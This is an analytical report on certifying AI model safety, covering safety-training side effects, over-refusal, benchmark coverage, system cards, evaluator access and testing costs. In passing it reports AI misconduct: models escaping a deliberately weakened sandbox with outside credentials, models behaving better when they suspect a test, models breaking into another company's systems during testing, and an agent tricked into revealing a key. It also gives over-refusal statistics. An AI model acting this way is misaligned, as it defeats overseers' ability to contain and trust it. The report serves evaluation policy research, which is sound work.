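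The evidence that side effects exist is stronger than the evidence that they do more harm than good. In the 18 models that Meng and colleagues modified themselves, 42 changes were for the worse and 37 for the better. Most of the imbalance comes from 14 models released by other researchers, in which 41 changes were for the worse and 8 for the better. All the models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters. Each comparison also repeated the same prompts five times, so a significant change might not carry over to other prompts.

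Still, a developer could not have predicted these effects from general knowledge. The same safety training made a small Llama model's judgements about privacy 28% worse by the study's measure, but improved a larger Llama model's by 9%. Ordinary training doesn't fully explain the harm. In one case, a privacy fix raised a model's willingness to help with misuse by 35%, while a similar amount of training on school mathematics lowered it by 6%.

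A quick retest can miss the damage a safety fix does to other properties. After one such fix, a Mistral model was no more willing than before to answer direct requests for private information, but an attack to extract memorised email addresses succeeded 60% more often. A regulator that accepts a quick check of the other 19 properties after a fix might therefore approve a model that is worse than the one it rejected.

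Larger changes carry the same danger. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models and scored them from 0 to 100 in nine areas. GPT-5 scored almost four points higher overall than GPT-4o, but 22 points lower on privacy. Privacy scores fell by at least two points in five of the seven model families they compared across generations. Those comparisons can't identify the cause, since companies change many things between generations. In a closer comparison, the base model stayed the same but was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and its score for withstanding deliberately misleading inputs fell from 56.9 to 2.6.

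### Over-refusal and the safety tax

The best-known conflict is between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Across the 121 models, Deniz and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between resistance to jailbreaks and willingness to answer benign prompts. The tension is real but modest, since the correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variation between models. Individual models can show it much more strongly, as with Claude 3.5, which scored 99.3 for safety alignment and 67.2 for avoiding needless refusals.

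Safety training can also damage a model's reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and trained it on 1,000 examples of short, direct refusals. The share of harmful questions to which it gave harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. That is lower than the 40.8% the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason.

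Training on refusals with longer reasoning reduced accuracy by only 7.1 points, but harmful answers fell only to 30.8%. On another model, LIMO32B, the same training reduced accuracy on graduate-level science questions by eight points and didn't reduce harmful answers at all. So the accuracy lost for a given amount of safety varies.

Later work has considerably reduced this loss of reasoning accuracy. Huang and colleagues had guessed that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would write anyway. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by rewriting the examples to match the target model. This improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training on the direct refusals, while maintaining safety.

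Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, change the training step instead. Each step moves the model's parameters in a direction that improves safety, g_s, and a direction that improves reasoning, g_r. When the two conflict, meaning that g_s · g_r is negative, their method replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) × g_r

This method removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44 to 93, while the average for mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. On the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, a general knowledge score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The method cancels the conflict only to a first approximation, so the paper's claim to have effectively eliminated the loss of capability is slightly too strong, but the remaining loss is small.

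Over-refusal has been harder to reduce. Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of safety training on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that resemble them.

| Model or safety training | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model without extra safety training | 5% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59% |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97% |
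| SAVeR², without harmless examples in training | 48% | 99% |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples in training | 22% | 96% |

These refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers chose prompts that invite mistakes. But if a regulator required a safety score of at least 95% and needless refusals below 10% on these tests, three of the six models would meet the safety requirement, two would meet the refusal requirement, and none would meet both. The developer of such a model would need a better training method, or the regulator would have to relax one of the requirements. More trials wouldn't help, because the model didn't fail by chance.

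A regulator might not require developers to show that a model avoids needless refusals, because those refusals aren't dangerous. Developers could then easily satisfy the safety requirements with a model that refuses too much, and customers would get one that won't explain how to kill a process on a computer.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Properties can conflict within one model, but another kind of interaction arises when a company connects a model to tools or to other models. For example, one AI agent may be able to read customer records but not send anything outside the company, while another can send email but not read the records. Neither agent can leak customer data alone, but together they can if they are able to pass messages to each other.

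Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this into a theorem. A system starts with a set of capabilities, and rules state which capabilities together produce new ones. The closure of the set is everything the system can eventually reach by applying the rules. The system is safe if its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden capabilities. Spera's example has capabilities u₁ and u₂, a forbidden capability f, and one rule:

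u₁ and u₂ together produce f

The closure of {u₁} is just {u₁}, which is safe, and the closure of {u₂} is just {u₂}, which is also safe. But the closure of {u₁, u₂} is {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe. Two safe sets can therefore combine into an unsafe one, and testing them separately would not reveal this.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The more useful result concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe combinations that become safe if any one member is removed. A system is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one of these sets. Listing them for a large system can take an impractical amount of computation, but an evaluator who has the list can check a new combination of agents quickly. A company could use the list to require human approval before any agent gets access to both the customer records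 and the email account.

The method depends on knowing the rules. If nobody has realised that two capabilities produce a third, the closure won't include the third and the system will look safe. Spera found dependencies on several capabilities at once in 42.6% of recorded tasks from two public collections of AI tool use. Joint dependencies are therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how often they are dangerous, since most of them resemble a travel agent's need for both a price and a visa check before booking a flight.

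The theorem is also easy to over-apply. If a complete system meets each of 20 requirements, it meets all 20, and no hidden interaction can change that. Certification can miss a harm when a regulator certifies a part and someone uses it in a larger system, or when no requirement covers the harm that the combination makes possible. A certificate for an AI agent should therefore state which tools and other agents it covers.

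Testing every combination of tools is rarely possible. With 20 tools, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If a tester divided 60,000 trials equally among the pairs, each pair would get about 316. Even if no failures occurred, the upper limit on each pair's failure rate would be about 1 in 105, and no trials would be left for the groups of three. Testing the exact set of tools that customers will have is a much better use of the trials.

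### The Verification Tax

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that better models are harder to audit, and gives a formula under which long lists look almost hopeless. Its subject is calibration, which is whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, about 900 are right. An auditor measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, using questions with known answers, or labels. To measure the gap to within δ, the number of labels has to be roughly

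m ≥ L × ε / δ³

Here ε is the model's error rate, and L describes how sharply the gap can change with confidence. Because δ is cubed, halving it takes eight times as many labels.

For K groups of people, the smallest of which makes up a share π of the population, Wang gives

m ≥ K × L × ε / (π × δ³)

With 10 groups, a smallest share of 5%, an error rate of 5%, a precision of 0.02 and L = 1, the total is 1.25 million labels. Wang uses these values to illustrate what the EU's AI Act might demand of a high-risk system, and compares the total with about 707,000 labelled images in three collections of chest X-rays.

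The total is too high because it adds up the groups as if none of them could share a sample. Dividing by π already makes the sample big enough for the smallest group. A random sample of 125,000 people would contain about 6,250 from a group with a 5% share, which is the number the formula requires, and at least as many from each of the others. The same 125,000 labels could serve all 10 groups, with a modest increase if all the results have to hold together. An auditor who could recruit 6,250 people from each group would need only 62,500. (Wang also shows that choosing the test questions adaptively would cut even the original total to 25,000.)

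Most requirements about severe risks don't concern calibration, so the cube doesn't apply to them. To show that a model rarely leaks data, a tester only has to count leaks. If the permitted failure rate becomes ten times lower, the tester needs ten times as many trials under the 3/n rule. For calibration, a tester needs 100 times as many labels when the error rate is ten times lower, if the precision has to improve by the same factor.

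Wang also finds that the cost can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a chain of AI components. In one example, the cost after ten steps is 1,024 times that for a single model. This growth doesn't apply to estimating failure rates either, because a tester can run the whole chain, check the final result and apply the 3/n rule, however many steps the chain has.

The difficulty of detecting rare events does carry over. Wang shows that calibration errors become undetectable when the number of labels multiplied by the error rate falls below about 1. The 3/n rule implies that roughly the same is true of severe failures.

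Small groups are a problem here too. Suppose 5% of a model's users write in Swahili, and a tester draws 3,000 trials at random from normal use. Only about 150 will be in Swahili, so the limit for those users is 1 failure in 50, even though the overall limit is 1 in 1,000. Requiring a safeguard to work in every language therefore means setting a separate requirement for each language.

Calibration itself matters for some safeguards. For example, a company might send a request to a human reviewer whenever a classifier is more than 20% confident that the request is dangerous. If that 20% is meant to be a true probability, Wang's original formula applies directly.

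### Correlated properties and shared tests

The 36% chance of passing all 20 tests applies when each test wrongly fails a safe model independently of the others. If these false failures tend to coincide, a safe model is more likely to pass. In the extreme case, where a safe model fails either all of the tests or none, it passes 95% of the time. But if false failures never coincided, 20 tests with a 5% false failure rate each would reject every safe model, because each model would fail exactly one test. Tests that share prompts or graders will probably have false failures that coincide more often than chance, which would raise the pass rate above 36%.

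Deniz and colleagues found that models which hallucinate less also tend to write more secure code (a correlation of 0.73), and that models which withstand misleading inputs also tend to cope with unusual writing styles (0.75). A regulator that has seen a good result on one property in a pair can reasonably expect a good result on the other, and might require less new evidence for it. This inference doesn't work for privacy, whose correlations with the other eight areas average only 0.13 in absolute value.

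Broad categories can also hide large differences. In Deniz and colleagues' jailbreak resistance tests, the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 47 points. A model that refuses a request framed as role-play may comply when someone writes the same request in code. For certification, it is better to treat resistance to each kind of jailbreak as a separate property.

Using the same trials for several requirements reduces the number of trials needed the most. Suppose a tester runs 60,000 sessions in which a model works as an office assistant, and checks every session for all 20 kinds of failure. If none occurs, the limit on each failure rate is 1 in 20,000. With the Bonferroni correction for all 20 together, each limit is 1 in 10,000, which is 20 times stricter than when the tester split the trials. Arawjo notes that this correction is too strict when results share test items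 and depend strongly on one another, so the true limits may be slightly lower.

A session can test all 20 requirements only if it gives the model a realistic chance to fail in all 20 ways. An office assistant with no internet access, for example, can't break into another company's systems, and biological uplift needs its own trials with people. If the requirements fall into five groups, and those within each group can share sessions, each group gets 12,000 trials and the corrected limit is about 1 in 2,000. That is still four times stricter than the limit from separate tests.

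Someone must also grade each of the 60,000 sessions against all 20 requirements, which takes 1.2 million judgements. Testers often give this work to a language model. Arawjo found that running statistical tests directly on such a judge's scores produces too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement this risk is greatest when the judge and human graders agree almost perfectly. A biased judge could pass a violating model far more than 5% of the time, so Berger's limit would no longer hold. Testers can correct the results by having people grade a small sample and using it to estimate the judge's bias. That bias may differ by requirement (lenient on privacy but strict on weapons, for example), so each requirement needs its own human-graded sample. Sharing sessions across requirements therefore saves much more computing time than expert time.

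## How complete are safety evaluations in practice?

A developer that has to show its model has 20 properties can fall short by leaving some untested or by testing them too lightly to support a conclusion. Anyone with the published documents can count the properties tested. Thoroughness is harder to judge, because it depends on how long the testers had, which version of the model they used and how they scored doubtful results.

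### Public benchmarks and the EU's list

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well public benchmarks cover the items that the EU Code tells developers to consider, which they count as 13 capabilities and 9 propensities. They searched the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for commonly used benchmarks, left out tests of pure coding or mathematics, and kept five. They then added a newer benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether its coverage was better. The six contain 194,955 questions, of which 115,700 come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions.

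The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify every question by which of the 22 items it tested. They then compared the model's labels with those experts had assigned by hand to 597 questions. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

| Item on the EU list | Questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
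|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 | 0.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
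| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 | 0% |

Each share is an average over the six benchmarks, which keeps MMLU from dominating the result. The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can test several items. The table leaves out ten items, two of which (colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them) also had no questions.

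The questions cover 17 of the 22 items, or 77%, if one question per item is enough. Coverage drops to 55% if an item needs at least 100 questions. Even if each of the 17 CBRN questions were a fair test for the same failure, passing all of them would only rule out failure rates above about 16%.

The large question counts make coverage look better than it is. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where the judge counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Only 738 come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to get models to repeat falsehoods. Most of the questions on images and other media are plain text that describes a diagram. Most of the misalignment questions are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, which a model could answer perfectly while still ignoring its user's instructions.

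The judge's labels are also open to some doubt. It labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. Prandi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the benchmark addresses future risks, but the exam consists of hard academic questions, few of which could reveal harmful intent. The judge also labelled 1,852 questions as testing hallucination and 1,855 as testing reliability, so it probably applied the three labels as a block. The hand-labelled sample included only 30 questions from this benchmark and probably few or no examples of the rarest items. The zeros are still believable, since an exam question is unlikely to test whether a model can hide from its overseers.

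Prandi and colleagues grouped the questions by the EU's four main risks and found that 88.2% covered harmful manipulation, 1.7% CBRN, 0.8% cyber offence and 0.4% loss of control. The manipulation figure includes every question about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, address manipulation directly, so on a stricter count all four risks have very little coverage.

These results describe general-purpose public benchmarks. Developers use other tests for dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues also surveyed company documents and found one such test, the biosecurity test SecureBio, which is not among the six benchmarks, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A low score for public benchmarks therefore means that a developer can't satisfy the EU Code with them alone, but it doesn't show how much the developer tests in other ways.

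### What developers test

The companies' own tests are broadest in the areas that public benchmarks cover least. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, runs to about 210 pages and has sections on automated AI research and on capabilities for evading safeguards, two of the items for which Prandi and colleagues found no benchmark questions. The card has no separate section on self-replication or on nuclear and radiological weapons, although it covers chemical and biological weapons at length.

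OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra adds alignment evaluations to the tests the company's framework requires. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, from November 2025, covers every category in the company's framework, though its approach to misalignment is "exploratory". On paper, Google's tests for that model therefore covered all four of the EU's risks, with loss of control the least developed.

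Evaluations vary much more in depth than in breadth. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 fills almost 50 pages, while its test of whether the model can run an influence campaign gets about two. On that test, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because models appeared to have reached the top of the test's scale and because the targets were simulated people. The test still counts towards breadth, because manipulation is one of the EU Code's four main risks.

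Saturation also affects cybersecurity, which developers have tested for years. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the November system card for those models shows ExploitBench as essentially saturated. On a harder test, ExploitGym, the model solved 341 of 869 tasks. Some of the tasks have no solution, so the highest possible score is below 869 and the model has less room to improve than the result suggests. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported the same problem at an outside evaluator. Other tests are small. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of what companies test, describes one set of cyber uplift tests that uses eight challenges to measure four skills.

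Even when scores fall well below a test's maximum, it can be unclear whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. In Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, participants worked on difficult scientific scenarios for up to 16 hours. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach the company's higher biological threshold, and thezvi agrees but complains that nobody knows what number would have crossed it.

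Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research applies if its models double the pace of its AI progress. Thezvi quotes an estimated speedup of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 reruns of the calculation gave 2 or more. The system card nevertheless concluded that the model was under the threshold. A day after the release, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. Thezvi argues that the company had already met it. The estimate is too uncertain to confirm that, or to support a confident claim that the model was under the threshold.

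Test scores also depend on how a developer resolves doubtful cases, such as refusals. When Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). This assumes that the model was able to do the task but unwilling. It may overstate what Astra can do, but that is safer than understating it when the test is meant to measure the most a model can do. A developer that counted refusals as failures could report much lower scores for the same model.

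### Skipped tests and inherited conclusions

Developers also save effort by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. In May 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, reports that Anthropic therefore skipped a good deal of manual testing, and calls the decision understandable but a bad habit. In July Anthropic assessed the risks of Opus 5 largely by comparing it with Fable 5.

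A relative assessment like this makes sense for a model that is clearly weaker than its reference, but for a stronger model the comparison has to establish more. Anthropic presented its alignment argument for Mythos 5.2 as a list of changes to the argument for earlier models. It treated five of the eight main claims as unchanged and accepted that greater capability weakened parts of two others, but judged that the conclusions still held by a comfortable margin. Thezvi broadly agrees for this model but worries about repeating the approach, because each small change can be dismissed while the total grows. Any error in the original argument also carries over to every later argument that relies on it, and METR had already found serious gaps in the August version.

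Some new tests are much larger than the old ones. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Some of the improvement may come from that suspicion rather than from better behaviour, and running more scenarios of this kind would not separate the two explanations.

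### How long do outsiders get?

In July 2026, several outside testers said they had much less time with a model than the 20 business days the EU Code recommends. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some now had days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and reached its request limit before they could finish a large evaluation.

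Suppose four groups equally share a connection that can handle 1,000 trials a day. In 20 business days, each group can run 5,000 trials, or 250 for each of 20 properties. If the model never fails, the upper limit on each failure rate is about 1.2%. With only five days, each property gets about 62 trials and the limit rises to nearly 5%. Neither period allows enough trials to learn much about the risk of a rare catastrophe, and five days of testing could miss even fairly common failures.

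The testers in Axios' report described their own experience, and nobody knows how typical it is. Company documents don't give enough detail to tell. Anthropic states in the system card for Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations itself and that outside evaluators tested various versions of the model, but the section on external testing doesn't give the number of days they had, so a reader can't tell whether any of them had 20.

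Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, the company committed to embedded outside evaluators, and AISI, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before it came out. Martino Lena points out that both decisions were Anthropic's to make. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. Chan attributes the short testing windows and limited connections to that dependence.

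Evaluators can also be given a different version of the model from the one released. AISI first reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview whose abilities differed substantially from the final version's, according to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, which was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a stronger version is a cautious way to set an upper bound on research ability, but it is a poor basis for claims about how the released model behaves.

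Evaluators who wait for the public version face different problems. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, after its release, Fable 5 refused some of independent testers' prompts and passed others to the weaker Opus 4.8, so their scores mixed results from two models. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts for 30 days, and a test loses its value once a developer might train on it. Outside evaluators need enough time, access to the model with its safeguards off, and a commitment about how the developer will handle their questions.

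The EU's AI Office no longer has to rely on voluntary access. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Hungary has proposed also placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

### Is testing before release too late?

Even 20 full days of testing may come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that testing just before release suits products whose main danger is to the customer, such as toys. A powerful AI model can do harm before release, for example if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it acts against its developer's wishes during training or internal use.

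METR adds that some of these risks are harder to reverse than a public release. A company can withdraw a model from the public and stop its own staff from using it, but someone could still steal the model's files as long as they exist. METR therefore recommends forecasting a model's abilities before training and testing it at least before widespread internal use, with stronger security and monitoring throughout. It still considers testing before release necessary. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks includes a separate risk report on internal use.

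The concern that a model could do harm before its release was partly hypothetical in 2025 and is much less so now. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. No test scheduled for the weeks before release would have prevented this, because the harm came from a test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, concluded that release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable misaligned model will already do harm in training or internal evaluations.

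Testing before release still matters because release multiplies the number of people who can misuse a model, which is probably the largest risk for biological weapons. Early test results can also become outdated because the model keeps changing, as AISI found with Mythos Preview. A certifier would need both early and pre-release tests, along with secure containment before the first dangerous test begins. Chan doubts that containment will keep working as models become much smarter than the people who build it. If it fails, testing earlier would also bring the danger forward.

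Gaps in a safety evaluation can also go unnoticed until the developer releases a new product built on the same model. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and on September 29 added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The model was the same, but an always-on agent has opportunities to do harm that a chatbot lacks. Tests completed before September 3 would cover dots only if they had included similar conditions.

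### What SaferAI's checklist measures

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, assessed how thoroughly 12 companies plan to manage these risks. It scored their published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

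| Area | Best existing commitments combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Most companies scored near zero for commitments to look for unknown risks, so their tests concentrate on risk categories that are already known. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. A company without such a definition can run a test and still have no rule for interpreting the result. This is roughly thezvi's complaint about the biological threshold.

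These scores measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may not match practice and that they scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company with the median score could triple it by copying the best passages from its rivals' documents, without running any more tests. A company that tests thoroughly but writes little down could score low. Anthropic's first-place score also predates its 2026 policy rewrite, and METR later found that the company's monitoring looked weaker than public evidence suggested.

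Companies' safety documents are still worth scoring because California holds companies to what they write. Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" in passages about major decisions like pausing development. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because it shows that outsiders have little to hold the company to. A high score shows only that they have something to check.

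### Have longer lists made testing shallower?

The available figures don't show how adding properties to a list affects the testing each one gets. That would require comparing the hours and trials spent on each property before and after the list grew. Bench-2-CoP counts questions at one point in time, SaferAI scores promises, and Axios' testers described their total time without breaking it down by property.

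Some of the evidence suggests that long lists are not the main cause. All six benchmarks in Bench-2-CoP predate the EU Code, so the Code can't be the reason they cover hallucination more than loss of control. Shallow testing also predates the Code. In November 2024, nine months before signatories had to follow it, Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) named the gap between the evaluations that safety decisions need and those that exist. Apollo reported that the people it spoke to shared a belief that evaluations could only spot-check a risk area, even where tests for it existed.

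Apollo Research expected the gap to widen because more capable models can do more things, each of which needs a more complicated test. This prediction has largely proved correct, as models have saturated cyber tests and some recognise when they are being evaluated. The cyber tests became saturated even though cybersecurity is on almost every list, long or short. Testers also blame fast releases, the cost of computing and their dependence on the companies for access, any of which could make testing shallower even if the number of requirements stayed the same.

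The case against long lists of requirements is inferred from developers' limited resources. Apollo estimated that one good set of evaluations can occupy a small research team for several months, and that running the tests is often only about a tenth of the total effort. If a developer has five such teams and each set takes four months, it can prepare tests for four properties in four months but needs 16 months for 20. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. On a schedule like that, a new requirement will probably get a quick test or take people away from an old one, unless the developer hires more people. Anthropic's two pages on influence campaigns fit this prediction, but the company may simply consider manipulation less dangerous than sabotage.

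Access time can matter as much as the length of the list. In the example of the shared connection, cutting access from 20 days to five makes each limit four times weaker, while lengthening the list from four properties to 20 makes each one five times weaker. A regulator that saw only the final results could easily blame the list for weak limits that a rushed launch had caused.

Better records would help separate the two. The lists are still growing, so there will be changes to study. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework in April 2026 to add another kind of capability level in some domains. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make judgement calls and require them to record each decision. Deciding when to stop testing is one of those calls. If developers also recorded the tester hours spent on each property up to that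 point, the AI Office could see whether testers spend less time on older requirements when a new one is added.

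## What does certification cost, and who pays?

Testers' time is probably the largest direct cost of certifying most safety properties. A developer also pays for computing, trials with volunteers, secure access for outsiders and documentation, and it loses sales while a finished model waits for approval. Secure facilities and company-wide paperwork cost roughly the same whether a rule lists four properties or 20, but test design, computing and expert review cost more with each added property. For a large developer, the total cost is small compared with revenue, and a few weeks' delay can easily cost more than the tests.

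### Computing

Ordinary benchmarks are cheap to run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of tasks such as coding, web browsing and airline customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. The cheapest benchmark averaged $13 per evaluation and the most expensive more than $450. The researchers estimated that evaluating Claude Opus 4.1 on the most expensive benchmark would cost about $20,000, so they left that evaluation out. The tools around a model also affect the price. On that benchmark, one combination of model and browsing software cost $171 and another $1,577, although accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

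Tests of dangerous abilities can cost much more per attempt. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* reports that, in the company's own tests, a run cost $3.81 on a cyber challenge that required exploiting misused cryptography, and $40.18 on one that required moving through a network and exploiting a recently disclosed flaw. The model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs on the cheaper challenge, so an attacker would spend $224 on average for each success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such a challenge as practically solved. A tester who stopped after 20 runs to save money would have a 71% chance of seeing no success.

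Short test runs can understate what a model can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models succeed more often when testers let them process more text on each task. A regulator that caps the computing budget for tests therefore risks passing models that an attacker with more money could use to complete tasks the models failed in testing.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. The second trend is the relevant one for certification, because certification concerns new models, but it rests on a handful of record-setting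 models and is a weak basis for a forecast. The paper mentions that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of reasoning puzzles. At that price, the 3,000 trials without a failure that rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost $9 million.

Searching for weaknesses in safeguards takes a lot of computing too. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older chip. At $1.50 an hour, testing this one property of one release would cost about $1 million.

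### Staff, materials and security

Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for running benchmarks, and that week costs far more in wages than a $13 evaluation. Writing a new test takes much longer. Apollo Research estimates that running tests is often only about a tenth of the effort, which suggests that cheaper computing will not reduce the total cost much.

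Some tests also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer had asked for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, built from serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal's team would have to buy these flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Twenty flaws, the number in OpenAI's V8 test, would cost $1 million to $2 million, and testers would need replacements once the flaws became public.

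One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. Astra's discovery of two zero-days suggests this might work. It would save the cost of buying flaws, but the model would be tested on other people's software.

Outside evaluators need good security, which they may struggle to afford. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker got one of its AI agents to reveal a key that gave access to a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR missed the theft partly because its own evaluations use a lot of computing and produce many spurious errors. The attacker used only publicly available models, but a similar theft from an evaluator with access to models that are unreleased or lack safeguards could let an attacker use those models.

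### The Article 28b estimate

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of what a general-purpose model's developer would pay. It concerns Article 28b of the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act, which would have required developers to test their models, involve independent experts, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. The Future Society, a nonprofit that was arguing for stricter rules at the time, put the cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model.

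| | Model at 10^24 operations | Model at 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €1.41 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €1.99 billion |
| Share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The internal cost estimate for the smaller model covers five people's salaries for three months. Two are researchers on €424,906 a year, the highest salary The Future Society found in a job advertisement, and three are operations or legal staff on €200,000. The work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute. It is in addition to the testing that developers already did, so the estimate covers only the extra cost of the law, not the full cost of evaluation.

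An outside evaluation of the smaller model takes one month and requires ten days of expert time at $3,000 a day. With a flat fee of €30,000 and the developer's staff to support the evaluators, it costs about €92,000. A 10% chance of failing and paying for a second evaluation raises the estimate to €101,000. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the evaluation takes three months, and the chance of repeating it is 90%.

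These assumptions are generous about salaries, but the evaluation budgets consist almost entirely of wages and fees, with no separate allowance for computing or for trials with people. The investment figure includes the full purchase price of the chips, although a developer can reuse them for later models. If only a quarter of the hardware cost were attributed to the 10^26 model, the share would rise from 0.07% to about 0.26%, which is still small.

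The Future Society never varied the number of properties in its estimate, which is a bigger problem for anyone choosing between a short and a long list. The estimate fixes expert time at ten days, which allows two and a half days per property for a list of four, but only half a day per property for a list of 20. The estimated cost is the same for both lists, so it provides no evidence that a longer list is cheap to test properly.

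### The 17% figure

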